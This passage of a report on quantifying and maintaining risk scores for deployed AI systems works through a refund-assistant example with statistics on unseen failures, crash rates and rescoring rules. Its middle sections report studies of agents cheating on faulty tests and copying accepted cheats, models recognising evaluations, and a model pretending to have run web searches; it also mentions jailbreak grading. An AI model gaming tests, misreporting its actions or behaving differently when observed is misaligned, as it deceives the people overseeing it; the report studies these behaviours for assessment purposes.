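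Weights are also meaningless without units. If the clinic recorded dangerous advice per 10,000 conversations and changed nothing else, A's total would be 1.0 and B's would be 1.8, and the clinic would buy the wrong system. It is safer to set weights by asking how many disclosures would be as bad as one piece of dangerous advice. The clinic's original weights imply about 2.3 disclosures. A doctor may well find that figure far too low, which is a good reason to state it openly.

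A weighted total, like Canada's questionnaire, also lets a good result in one area offset a bad one in another, unless the clinic sets a separate limit on each measure. A limit of five pieces of dangerous advice per 100,000 conversations would exclude A no matter how well it protected patients' data.

### Tying the score to an operating domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that assessors should define where a system will operate before they rate its risks. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from driverless cars, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow.

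Khlaaf describes an AI system's domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. The assessor works through combinations of these to find hazards, rates each hazard by severity and frequency, then adds safeguards and rates it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. It may miss a cancer on darker skin, a hazard she rates as critical in severity and probable in frequency.

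This rating comes from a risk matrix, so it has the weaknesses that Cox identified. Khlaaf's paper also does not cover how to estimate likelihoods. Its contribution is to require assessors to specify what the rating refers to.

A general-purpose model has no natural domain. A car maker designs a car for roads, whereas people use the same chatbot for poetry, tax returns and chest pains. Khlaaf accepts that the number of possible applications makes the risk of such models "intractable" to evaluate as a whole. Even without their subdivisions, her headings give 6,384 combinations for one application and over 100,000 for the 17 areas of application she lists. An assessor can quickly dismiss most of these for a refund assistant, but not for a model that people might use for anything.

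She proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. The EU AI Act also classifies AI systems largely by use.

This is the right approach for the retailer and the clinic, which both know what they want the model to do. It works less well for the model's developer, who would have to assess hundreds of uses or leave most of the work to customers with less expertise and less access to the model. A chatbot's domain is also harder to enforce than a car's. A driverless taxi can be programmed to stay within the area it was designed for, but people can type anything into a chatbot. A shopper can ask the refund assistant about a rash, and a written domain doesn't stop the assistant from answering.

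It makes sense for the developer to publish a profile of test results, with the conditions of each test, and for the buyer to supply the exposure, the severity and the chance that errors are corrected. The clinic would then need new figures for patients and nurses, but could reuse some of the developer's failure rates, as far as they carry over to its own conditions.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars have an advantage over chatbots because people already agree on a unit of exposure, which is distance driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads, excluding freeways. These are its figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

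| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's crash rate is lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but its reduction relative to human drivers is much larger in San Francisco because human drivers there crash more than three times as often as in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with that of Phoenix drivers would make the reduction appear to be 66 percent instead of 90. The danger per mile also varies within a city, so Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Some of the differences between cities may be due to chance, since Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes.

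The definition of a crash matters as much as the unit of exposure. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using data from 2021 to 2024. It counted every crash that a person would typically report to the police, with or without an injury. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, the city with the largest reduction in Waymo's own figures. In Austin, where the data covered few miles, it was 4 percent higher. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS found an overall reduction of 81 percent, close to Waymo's own 82 percent.

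The IIHS had to do a lot of work to make the comparison fair, because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people don't report about half of their crashes. It looked at 736 reported crashes that happened on public roads with the automation switched on, and judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their mileage.

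Chatbots have no standard unit for failure rates, as cars have the mile. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the refund assistant pays a wrong refund in 0.56 percent of conversations. If a tenth of conversations involve a refund request, that is 5.6 percent of requests. The clinic might prefer failures per patient, and a company whose agents work for hours on one task might prefer failures per task or per hour. Until a field agrees on a unit, an assessor should publish the counts of failures, conversations and relevant requests, so that others can calculate the rate they need.

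### When the failure rate depends on the setting

Weights and units can adjust for the consequences of a failure, but not for changes in the failure rate. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a harm rate depends on the model, the judge's rules, how the testers try to cause harm, whom they are worried about and how they choose their samples.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests demanded a wrong answer. An agent could act honestly by failing that test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

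When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A buyer who relied on the solo rate would expect 70 of 1,000 agents to cheat, but the team result implies that 940 would if all of them had seen an accepted cheat.

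Buyers can't fix this by multiplying every solo rate by the same factor, because models react differently. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

When there was no cheat to copy, GPT-4.1 cheated the least, but with 78 agents in each group, the difference between it and Terra could be due to chance. After seeing one accepted cheat, it clearly cheated more than Terra. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5 separately, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

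Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A rubric might rate that reviewer as a strong safeguard because it detects almost every cheat, without accounting for its weaker effect on what other agents do next. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat. With a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82 percent for an accepted one.

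Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect was small when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes: 39 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents with no earlier cheat to see. Nobody has shown that refund assistants would copy each other's wrong refunds, but if the retailer plans to run several assistants that can read a shared log of approved refunds, it should test them with such a log. Khlaaf's list of the people and roles in a system's domain has no entry for other AI agents, so an assessor today should add one.

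### Do safety tests predict behaviour in use?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how AI systems behave in the real world. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating narrow test results as evidence of broader safety.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other took a random sample of recent real conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply.

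One comparison of difficult prompts and replayed conversations covered types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half after release. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether each type would become more or less common 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, while the replayed conversations did so 92 percent of the time. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare and severe failures, but a change in a model's score on them is weak evidence about ordinary use.

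The replayed conversations were much less reliable as forecasts of exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than a no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the tools behaved. If the two systems had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

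Replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent private data raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. So conversations from other users and an earlier time still gave a rough idea of the rates, at least when both sets came from general chat.

Part of the problem with ordinary tests is that models can recognise them and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from each kind of traditional test as tests, but mislabelled only 5.4 percent of real conversations that way.

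These forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic in the sample. OpenAI left out business accounts and software that connects directly to its models, and a retailer or clinic would probably use the models in one of these ways. The clinic could apply the same method to its own records by replaying past phone calls between patients and nurses and having doctors check the model's replies. The results would be a better guide to the clinic's risk than the refund assistant's score, though patients may describe their symptoms differently to a machine.

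## Estimating what the assessment has missed

The refund assistant will eventually fail in a way that its test didn't show. This can happen in three ways, and statistics help with two of them.

The retailer may already know about the failure, but it may be too rare for the test to detect. For example, the judge flagged no disclosures of private data in 3,000 conversations. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of such disclosures, and extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts can sometimes tighten this limit.

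The failure may instead be of a kind nobody has seen, even though customers use the assistant just as they did in the test. Nobody can count such failures directly, but the test contains indirect evidence of how common they are.

Conditions may also change. The retailer might start selling plane tickets, or fraudsters might get a new tool for forging receipts. The test conversations would then reflect the old conditions, and no formula could use them to calculate the failure rate under the new ones.

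### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose reviewers read the 45 conversations that the judge flagged, confirm 15 as real failures, and sort these into eight kinds:

| Kind of wrong refund | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Item returned after the deadline | 6 |
| Full price paid back on a discounted item | 2 |
| Item that the customer never sent back | 2 |
| Same refund paid twice | 1 |
| Money sent to the wrong person | 1 |
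| Wrong currency | 1 |
| Gift card that the customer had already spent | 1 |
| Delivery charge that the shop doesn't refund | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds seen exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ observations

In this test, the estimate is 5 ÷ 3,000, or one conversation in 600. Correctly handled conversations count as one very common kind. If we take one conversation out of the test, the other 2,999 therefore include another of its kind unless it is one of the five failures seen only once. Five of the 3,000 conversations were unlike all the others, so the next conversation should be of a new kind about as often. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

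With about 2,740 conversations a day, the assistant would have four or five failures of unseen kinds on its first day. Once staff notice a kind of failure, it is no longer new, so they make fewer discoveries over time. But unless someone repairs the assistant, failures of these kinds continue at a rate of one in 600 conversations, or about 1,700 a year.

The retailer shouldn't add these unseen failures to its total. Its confirmed failure rate is 15 in 3,000, and the Good–Turing estimate implies that about a third of those failures in real use will be of kinds the test missed. At $40 each, they would cost $67,000 a year, which is already part of the $225,000 estimated for wrong refunds. But the method doesn't estimate how severe the unseen failures would be. If they cost as much as disclosures, they would come to $3.3 million a year.

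An estimate based on five failures is also rough. Its standard error is approximately √(kinds seen once + 2 × kinds seen twice) ÷ observations, which is √9 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about zero to one in 270. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing in its theory of hallucination, cites an error bound that holds however common or rare the kinds are. For 3,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, that bound is about 9 percentage points, far more than the assistant's whole failure rate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million conversations.

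### How many kinds are missing?

A second formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds. It takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

For the refund assistant this is 5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 6.25, so at least six more kinds probably exist.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare kinds are equally common, each appearing λ times on average in a test of this size. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With five kinds seen once and two seen twice, λ is 0.8, and the number never seen is 5 ÷ 0.8, which is again 6.25. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more are missing than the formula estimates, so Chao1 gives a lower bound.

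The estimate is unstable when the counts are small. If one of the two kinds seen twice had been seen a third time, the Chao1 estimate would have been 12.5.

The retailer can at least check the method by testing another 3,000 conversations. A related formula predicts that these would reveal three or four new kinds, and that a new kind would then appear about once in 1,300 conversations. If the second test reveals ten new kinds, the retailer should stop relying on the estimate.

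### The answer depends on the sorting

Someone has to decide when two failures count as the same kind. The table sorts the same 15 failures in four ways. When no kind appears exactly twice, Chao1 uses a different formula, *f*(*f* − 1) ÷ 2, where *f* is the number of kinds seen once.

| How reviewers sort the failures | Kinds | Seen once | Chance of a new kind | Unseen kinds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
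| All are "wrong refunds" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The eight kinds above | 8 | 5 | 1 in 600 | 6 |
| Late returns split into six by product | 13 | 11 | 1 in 273 | 30 |
| Every failure is its own kind | 15 | 15 | 1 in 200 | 105 |

The chance of a new kind of failure can't exceed the confirmed failure rate of one in 200, but the number of unseen kinds has no such limit. The retailer should therefore pay more attention to the chance of a new kind than to the number unseen. It should also set the rule for sorting failures into kinds before the test, since a supplier could otherwise improve its result by merging categories. A practical rule is to treat two failures as the same kind if one repair would prevent both.

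*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings only by activity, such as walking, gave 14 situations. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of use that fell in situations with too few observations rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

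Pal and colleagues also report that about 95 percent of use falls in situations with fewer than five observations, both in a finely sorted set of sensor data and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning, but it's weak evidence because sorting either dataset more coarsely would have given a lower figure. Despite the method's name, they calculated these results from the observed share of each situation, not with the Good–Turing formula. An unseen situation has an observed share of zero, so it adds nothing to the 95 percent. The figure is also not a failure rate, because a model may handle a thinly tested situation well.

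### What else has to be true

Both formulas assume that the observations are independent draws from the conditions of use. Repeated prompts break this assumption. Suppose the 3,000 conversations were 300 prompts run ten times each, and a prompt that fails once fails every time. Every kind of failure would appear at least ten times, so none would appear exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. The retailer should instead count the kinds of failure that appear in only one prompt and divide that number by 300.

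The judge also has to be able to detect the failure. If the retailer instructed it to look for wrong refunds and disclosures, it won't flag an assistant that promises a discount the shop doesn't offer, and the one-in-600 estimate covers only new kinds of wrong refund and disclosure. The retailer could partly fill this gap by having people read a few hundred unflagged conversations without a list of what to look for.

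Finally, the estimate assumes that nobody is deliberately looking for failures. Ordinary customers come across a new kind by accident, once in 600 conversations, but that rate may be too low for a fraudster who tries one idea after another and repeats whatever works.

### The record in software testing

The best evidence on these methods comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to the software under test. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that a tester has the same problem as an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. In the paper's main experiments, a species is the path that an input takes through the code. If no input has crashed the software so far, the chance that the next one follows a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. This bound covers only the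 inputs that the fuzzer can generate and the errors that the tester's tools can detect.

In one example, 12 hours of fuzzing an image library produced 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths seen only once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

Böhme then fuzzed six programs, running ten tests of 100 hours on each. After 12 hours, the Chao1 estimate was within 10 percent of the final number of paths for four of the programs. Reaching that accuracy took 48 hours for the other two. The Good–Turing estimates for any one program agreed to within a factor of ten across its ten tests. This shows that the estimates were repeatable, but doesn't show that they were correct.

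Some of the Chao1 estimates were badly wrong. Early in the tests of a video library, the estimated total was more than six times the number of paths eventually found. In one test of the image library, the number of paths found levelled off at about 2,000 and then jumped to about 2,500 after 65 hours. A tester who stopped on the second day would have believed the work was nearly complete. For a program that reads XML files, the estimate at 48 hours implied a total of roughly 9,900 paths, but the fuzzer had found over 10,800 on average by 800 hours.

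Later work identified two errors that push the Good–Turing estimate in opposite directions. The fuzzer in these tests keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to reach more. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such a fuzzer, because its chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. An engineer who trusted them might stop a test that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk. People who try to break an AI system's safeguards also build on what has worked, so the same bias probably affects estimates from their results.

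The other error makes the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one input can reach many new pieces of code at once, because some pieces can be reached only through others. In their example, the first input reaches 23 pieces, and the usual formula puts the "chance" of a new discovery at 23, or 2,300 percent. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth.

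The retailer may need the same correction. If the assistant confuses two customers, it might send money to the wrong person and in the wrong currency in a single conversation. If the five kinds seen once all came from two conversations, the estimate would be two in 3,000 rather than five in 3,000.

### Looking for new kinds of failure in AI systems

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. They did not use Good–Turing. Instead, they calculated how common a new kind could be without the search finding it:

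1. They assumed that the search always finds a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.
2. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, and allowed a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 percent each.
3. A kind that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times.
4. Twenty in 700,000 is 0.00286 percent, or one in 35,000.

If the assumptions hold, they can be 95 percent confident that no new kind of failure is more common than one in 35,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still see a kind of failure just below that limit almost 2,900 times a day. For the retailer's 3,000 conversations, the same calculation gives a limit of one in 150, which is higher than the assistant's total confirmed failure rate.

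The first assumption has little support so far. Williams and colleagues showed that their search would have caught one earlier surprise, the model's use of its web browser as a calculator, but that behaviour was fairly common. The second assumption is about something nobody has seen. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million, and that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

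### Searching on purpose

An assessor can also go looking for hazards that nobody has listed. Car makers have a standard for this, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but the software misreads the scene. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, which would look like this for the refund assistant:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
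|---|---|---|
| Known | A customer returns shoes on time | A customer asks for a refund after the deadline |
| Unknown | An unusual request that the assistant would handle well | An unusual request that would produce a wrong refund |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains how the standard treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The company evaluates each known scenario explicitly and changes the design if the risk is too high. For unknown scenarios, it has to show by statistical testing, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk meets criteria it set earlier. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios, counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk. One is to vary the details of a scenario, systematically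 or at random, until something goes wrong.

Before release, the company must also plan how it will monitor cars on the road. A recorder might save every case where the driver unexpectedly takes over. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which analyses errors in automated driving, any new problems then go back through the whole process. The retailer could similarly save every conversation that leads staff to reverse a refund.

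*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this process may never produce enough confidence if most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare events. Compare two cars that each meet a hazard once per 1,000 kilometres on average:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each one occurs | Once per 10,000 km | Once per 10 million km |
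| Share found in 100,000 km of testing | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| Risk left after fixing those | Almost none | 99% |

Both tests record about 100 hazardous events. In car A's test, each hazard appears about ten times. Car B's test reveals only about 100 of its 10,000 hazards, nearly all only once, and the Good–Turing estimate correctly gives about one new hazard per 1,000 kilometres. Counting the hazards seen only once is therefore a good way to tell whether fixing problems one at a time will work.

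Working through a taxonomy of hazards can reveal something that would never appear in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, such as a violent former partner asking for an address, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Varying the details of a scenario finds odd combinations quickly, but it makes them more common than they are in real use, so the Good–Turing formula doesn't apply to the results. The retailer should keep conversations from these deliberate searches separate from the random sample and calculate rates only from the sample.

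### Should the unforeseen have a probability?

Some philosophers think assessors should not attach a number to this kind of uncertainty. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in their chapter of *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* that talk of risk usually implies a meaningful probability, and that people often use AI systems in situations where there isn't one. They recommend borrowing from disaster planning, which divides risk into the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and their vulnerability. A city that can't prevent an earthquake can still reduce the harm by enforcing building standards and preparing shelters.

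The main reply is that people still have to make decisions. Jackson and colleagues observe that research on catastrophic AI risk mostly describes scenarios without giving their probabilities, which makes it hard to use for choosing safeguards, setting thresholds or comparing policies. Leaving unforeseen harms out of an expected-harm calculation has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero.

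In a more technical reply, He and colleagues want developers to prove that a system's average failure rate, over all the situations it meets, is below a limit. Nobody has to list the situations in advance, because a random sample of real use includes unforeseen failures in proportion to how often they happen.

This works well for new kinds of failure under unchanged conditions, where Good–Turing also works. It doesn't help when conditions change, because the sample comes from the old ones. A probability for that case would have to rest on someone's judgment about events with no record, and Zanotti and colleagues are right to distrust such a probability.

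The retailer can sometimes decide without such an estimate. Suppose the assistant saves $1 million a year, and the retailer fears an unforeseen failure that would cost $50 million. Launching is worthwhile in expectation only if the chance of that failure is below 2 percent a year. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the retailer can reduce the possible loss. It could limit the assistant to $20,000 of refunds a day and have staff check the accounts every week. It could then lose at most $140,000 in refunds before someone noticed, whatever the cause, and the assistant would still pay for itself if that happened seven times a year.

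## What the score should do when conditions change

Suppose that two months after launch, the retailer lets the refund assistant change customers' delivery addresses. The assistant's score at that point is an expected loss of $558,000 a year: $225,000 from wrong refunds and $333,000 from disclosures of private data. Nobody has tested what the assistant does when a thief asks it to redirect someone else's parcel, so the score no longer describes the system that customers are using. The retailer should have decided before launch what happens next. A workable procedure has five steps:

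1. Publish the assessed conditions and an expiry date with the score.
2. Watch for departures from those conditions.
3. Mark the score invalid when a departure occurs.
4. Apply a default decision until someone has reassessed the system.
5. Rescore, with new conditions and a new expiry date.

### Conditions and expiry

The conditions need to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether they still hold. "Customer service" is too vague, since it could include changing addresses. The retailer could publish something like this:

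| Condition | Assessed value |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with the instructions used in the test |
| Tools | Pay refunds of up to $200; read customer records |
| Users | Shoppers in the retailer's home country |
| Volume | Up to 1.2 million conversations a year |
| Requests | 8 to 12 percent of conversations ask for a refund |
| Safeguards | Daily limit of $20,000 on refunds; weekly check of the accounts |
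| Expiry | 20 weeks after the test |

The table is, in effect, the assistant's operational design domain, as Khlaaf uses the term.

The expiry date is there for changes that nobody notices. Suppose a harmful one occurs once every two years on average, costs $5,000 a week, and comes to light only when the retailer rescores the assistant, which costs $10,000. If the retailer rescores every *T* weeks, such a change lasts *T*/2 weeks on average, so

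yearly cost = $10,000 × 52/*T* + 0.5 × $5,000 × *T*/2

| Weeks between scores | Rescoring | Unnoticed changes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $130,000 | $5,000 | $135,000 |
| 13 | $40,000 | $16,250 | $56,250 |
| 20 | $26,000 | $25,000 | $51,000 |
| 26 | $20,000 | $32,500 | $52,500 |
| 52 | $10,000 | $65,000 | $75,000 |

The best interval is about 20 weeks, but any interval from three to six months costs nearly the same, so the retailer doesn't need precise inputs. Because the best interval varies with the square root of the costs, the retailer should rescore twice as often if unnoticed changes cost four times as much.

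### Triggers

Some events should end a score's validity before it expires.

| Trigger | Example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The assistant can change addresses | New harms, and old harms that the tool makes easier |
| New group of users | The shop opens in another country | Failure rates, exposure and severity |
| Model update | The supplier replaces the model | Every failure rate |
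| Incident | A customer's address reaches a stranger | The cause, then the disclosure rate |
| Failure of a new kind | The assistant promises a discount that doesn't exist | The list of harms |
| Change outside the system | Criminals get a better tool for forging receipts | The rate and success of attempted fraud |

A model update requires the most work, even if the supplier describes it as minor. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so nobody can tell from a description of the update which behaviours have changed. If the automated judge runs on the same model, its error rates need checking too.

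An incident doesn't always raise the estimated risk. With the Jeffreys prior, the retailer's 3,000 clean tests gave an estimate of 167 disclosures a year. If the first disclosure happens in the 100th real conversation, the estimate rises to about 480. If it happens in the 10,000th, the estimate falls to about 115, because the 9,999 clean conversations before it also count as evidence (assuming staff would have noticed any disclosure).

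The retailer should investigate in either case. Khlaaf explains that hardware often fails at random, as when a part wears out, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that their cause remains until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. A disclosure may therefore recur when another customer asks the same question.

The trigger for new kinds of failure needs a minimum severity. Four or five new kinds could appear on the first day, by the Good–Turing estimate, so the score would rarely be valid if a minor one, such as a refund in the wrong currency, could invalidate it. The retailer could limit this trigger to failures that cost more than $1,000 or cause a harm that the score doesn't count.

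### Which default to apply

Reassessing the assistant with its new tool takes time, say four weeks, and the retailer has to decide what to do meanwhile. Suppose that:

- customers ask for 1,000 address changes a week;
- staff currently make each change at a cost of $5, and would need $3 of working time to approve one that the assistant had prepared;
- each parcel that a thief redirects costs the retailer $300;
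- if thieves find a weakness, they redirect 100 parcels a week, of which staff approval would stop 90.

The simplest default is to keep the old score, which treats the harm from address changes as zero. Keeping the score costs nothing if the tool is harmless and $120,000 over the four weeks if thieves exploit the tool.

The effect of raising the score by a fixed step, which looks more cautious, depends on how close the old score was to a threshold. Suppose the retailer stops any assistant with an expected loss above $750,000 a year and considers steps of 25 and 50 percent, neither based on any evidence about stolen parcels. The 25 percent step raises the score from $558,000 to $697,500, and nothing else changes. The 50 percent step raises it to $837,000, and the retailer has to shut down the whole assistant, including the refunds it was handling acceptably. If the assistant saves $1 million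 a year, the shutdown costs $77,000 in lost savings over four weeks, plus $20,000 for staff to handle the address changes.

The retailer could instead treat the new function as high-risk and have staff approve every address change. Or it could declare the new version unscored and switch the address tool off until the assessment is complete.

| Default for four weeks | Cost if the tool is harmless | Cost if thieves exploit it |
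|---|---|---|
| Keep the old score | $0 | $120,000 |
| Raise it by 25 percent | $0 | $120,000 |
| Raise it by 50 percent | $97,000 | $97,000 |
| Treat as high-risk | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Unscored, tool switched off | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The middle column shows the cost of a false alarm. A missed change can cost more than the $120,000 in the last column, because nobody starts an assessment. At $30,000 a week, the loss would reach $600,000 by the 20-week expiry date, or $1.56 million in a year if the score did not expire.

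On these figures, keeping the old score is cheapest if the chance of exploitation is below 11 percent, staff approval is cheapest between 11 and 67 percent, and switching the tool off is cheapest above 67 percent. If the thefts cost ten times as much, the boundaries would fall to about 1 and 7 percent. The retailer doesn't know the chance of exploitation, so it needs an assessment.

Switching off a new tool or permission is probably the best default. The loss is small and known in advance, and the old score is valid again because the assistant returns to the conditions in which it was assessed. Staff approval would not make the old score valid again, because the new tool could raise the rate of wrong refunds even if every address change were genuine. For example, a customer could redirect a parcel legitimately, then claim that it never arrived and ask for a refund.

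The retailer can't switch off a change outside its control, such as a better tool for forging receipts, so it would have to treat refunds as high-risk, perhaps by lowering the daily limit. If only the volume differs slightly, such as 1.3 million conversations instead of 1.2 million, the retailer can scale the expected losses to the new volume and skip the other steps.

A strict default gives managers a reason to write vague conditions, since a score for "customer service" never becomes invalid. The retailer can reduce this temptation by making small reassessments quick. If 3,000 representative tests of address changes produced no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 52 wrong changes a year, costing about $15,600. The retailer would still need separate tests in which people try to steal parcels.

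A rubric alone is not enough for the reassessment. Under AIVSS, the new power might raise the assistant's tools score from 0.5 to 1, which would increase its total only from 7.4 to 7.6. An assessor could also reasonably leave the tools score at 0.5, and the total would not change.

### Who may change the level

A manager who wants the address tool back may argue that the calculated risk is too high. Anthropic has a rule for this in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around an AI model's safeguards. The company published the draft in July 2026, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). An assessor adds up scores on four measures to get a level from 0 to 4. People can raise this level if they think the calculation underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it.

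One reason Anthropic raises a level is that a jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known problems. The retailer could raise a level for the same reason if separate scores for refunds and address changes missed fraud that combines the two.

A floor stops wishful thinking from lowering the score, but it can also keep the score too high when an earlier estimate was wrong. For example, correcting for the judge's false positives cut the estimated cost of wrong refunds from $600,000 a year to $225,000. The retailer should allow corrections like this, because they replace an input with a better one and anyone can check them, but it should not let a manager make the same reduction just because the figure feels high.

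Anthropic also measures how much a jailbreak helps attackers compared with the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have scored high on capability gain. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak with the same result would get level 0.

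This is a good reason to put a date on every score. But the retailer would be mistaken to lower its own score on the grounds that criminals have other ways to steal. Anthropic's scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, while the retailer pays for every stolen parcel. A change in outside tools can also raise the retailer's risk, for example by making forgeries better.

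The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These resemble three of Anthropic's four measures. A gain must be measured against something, so the Forum probably kept some comparison with existing tools. The criteria don't show whether it kept the rule that people may raise a level but never lower it.

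### Detecting a change

The retailer makes many of the changes itself, so its release process is the most reliable way to detect them. If nobody can add a tool, widen a permission or switch models without checking the assessed conditions, the retailer will notice the addition of the address tool without any statistics. It needs other methods to detect changes in what customers ask and what criminals do.

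One method is to compare the distribution of current inputs with that in the assessment. Suppose customers asked for a refund in 10 percent of conversations during the assessment. With 2,740 conversations a day, the standard error of the daily share is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,740), or 0.57 percentage points. The retailer sets an alarm for days when the share is more than a chosen number of standard errors from 10 percent. In the table's example, the retailer tracks 20 such measures, and the true share of refund requests rises to 11 percent.

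| Alarm threshold | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the rise on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 332 | 40% |
| 3 standard errors | 20 | 11% |
| 4 standard errors | 0.5 | 1.5% |

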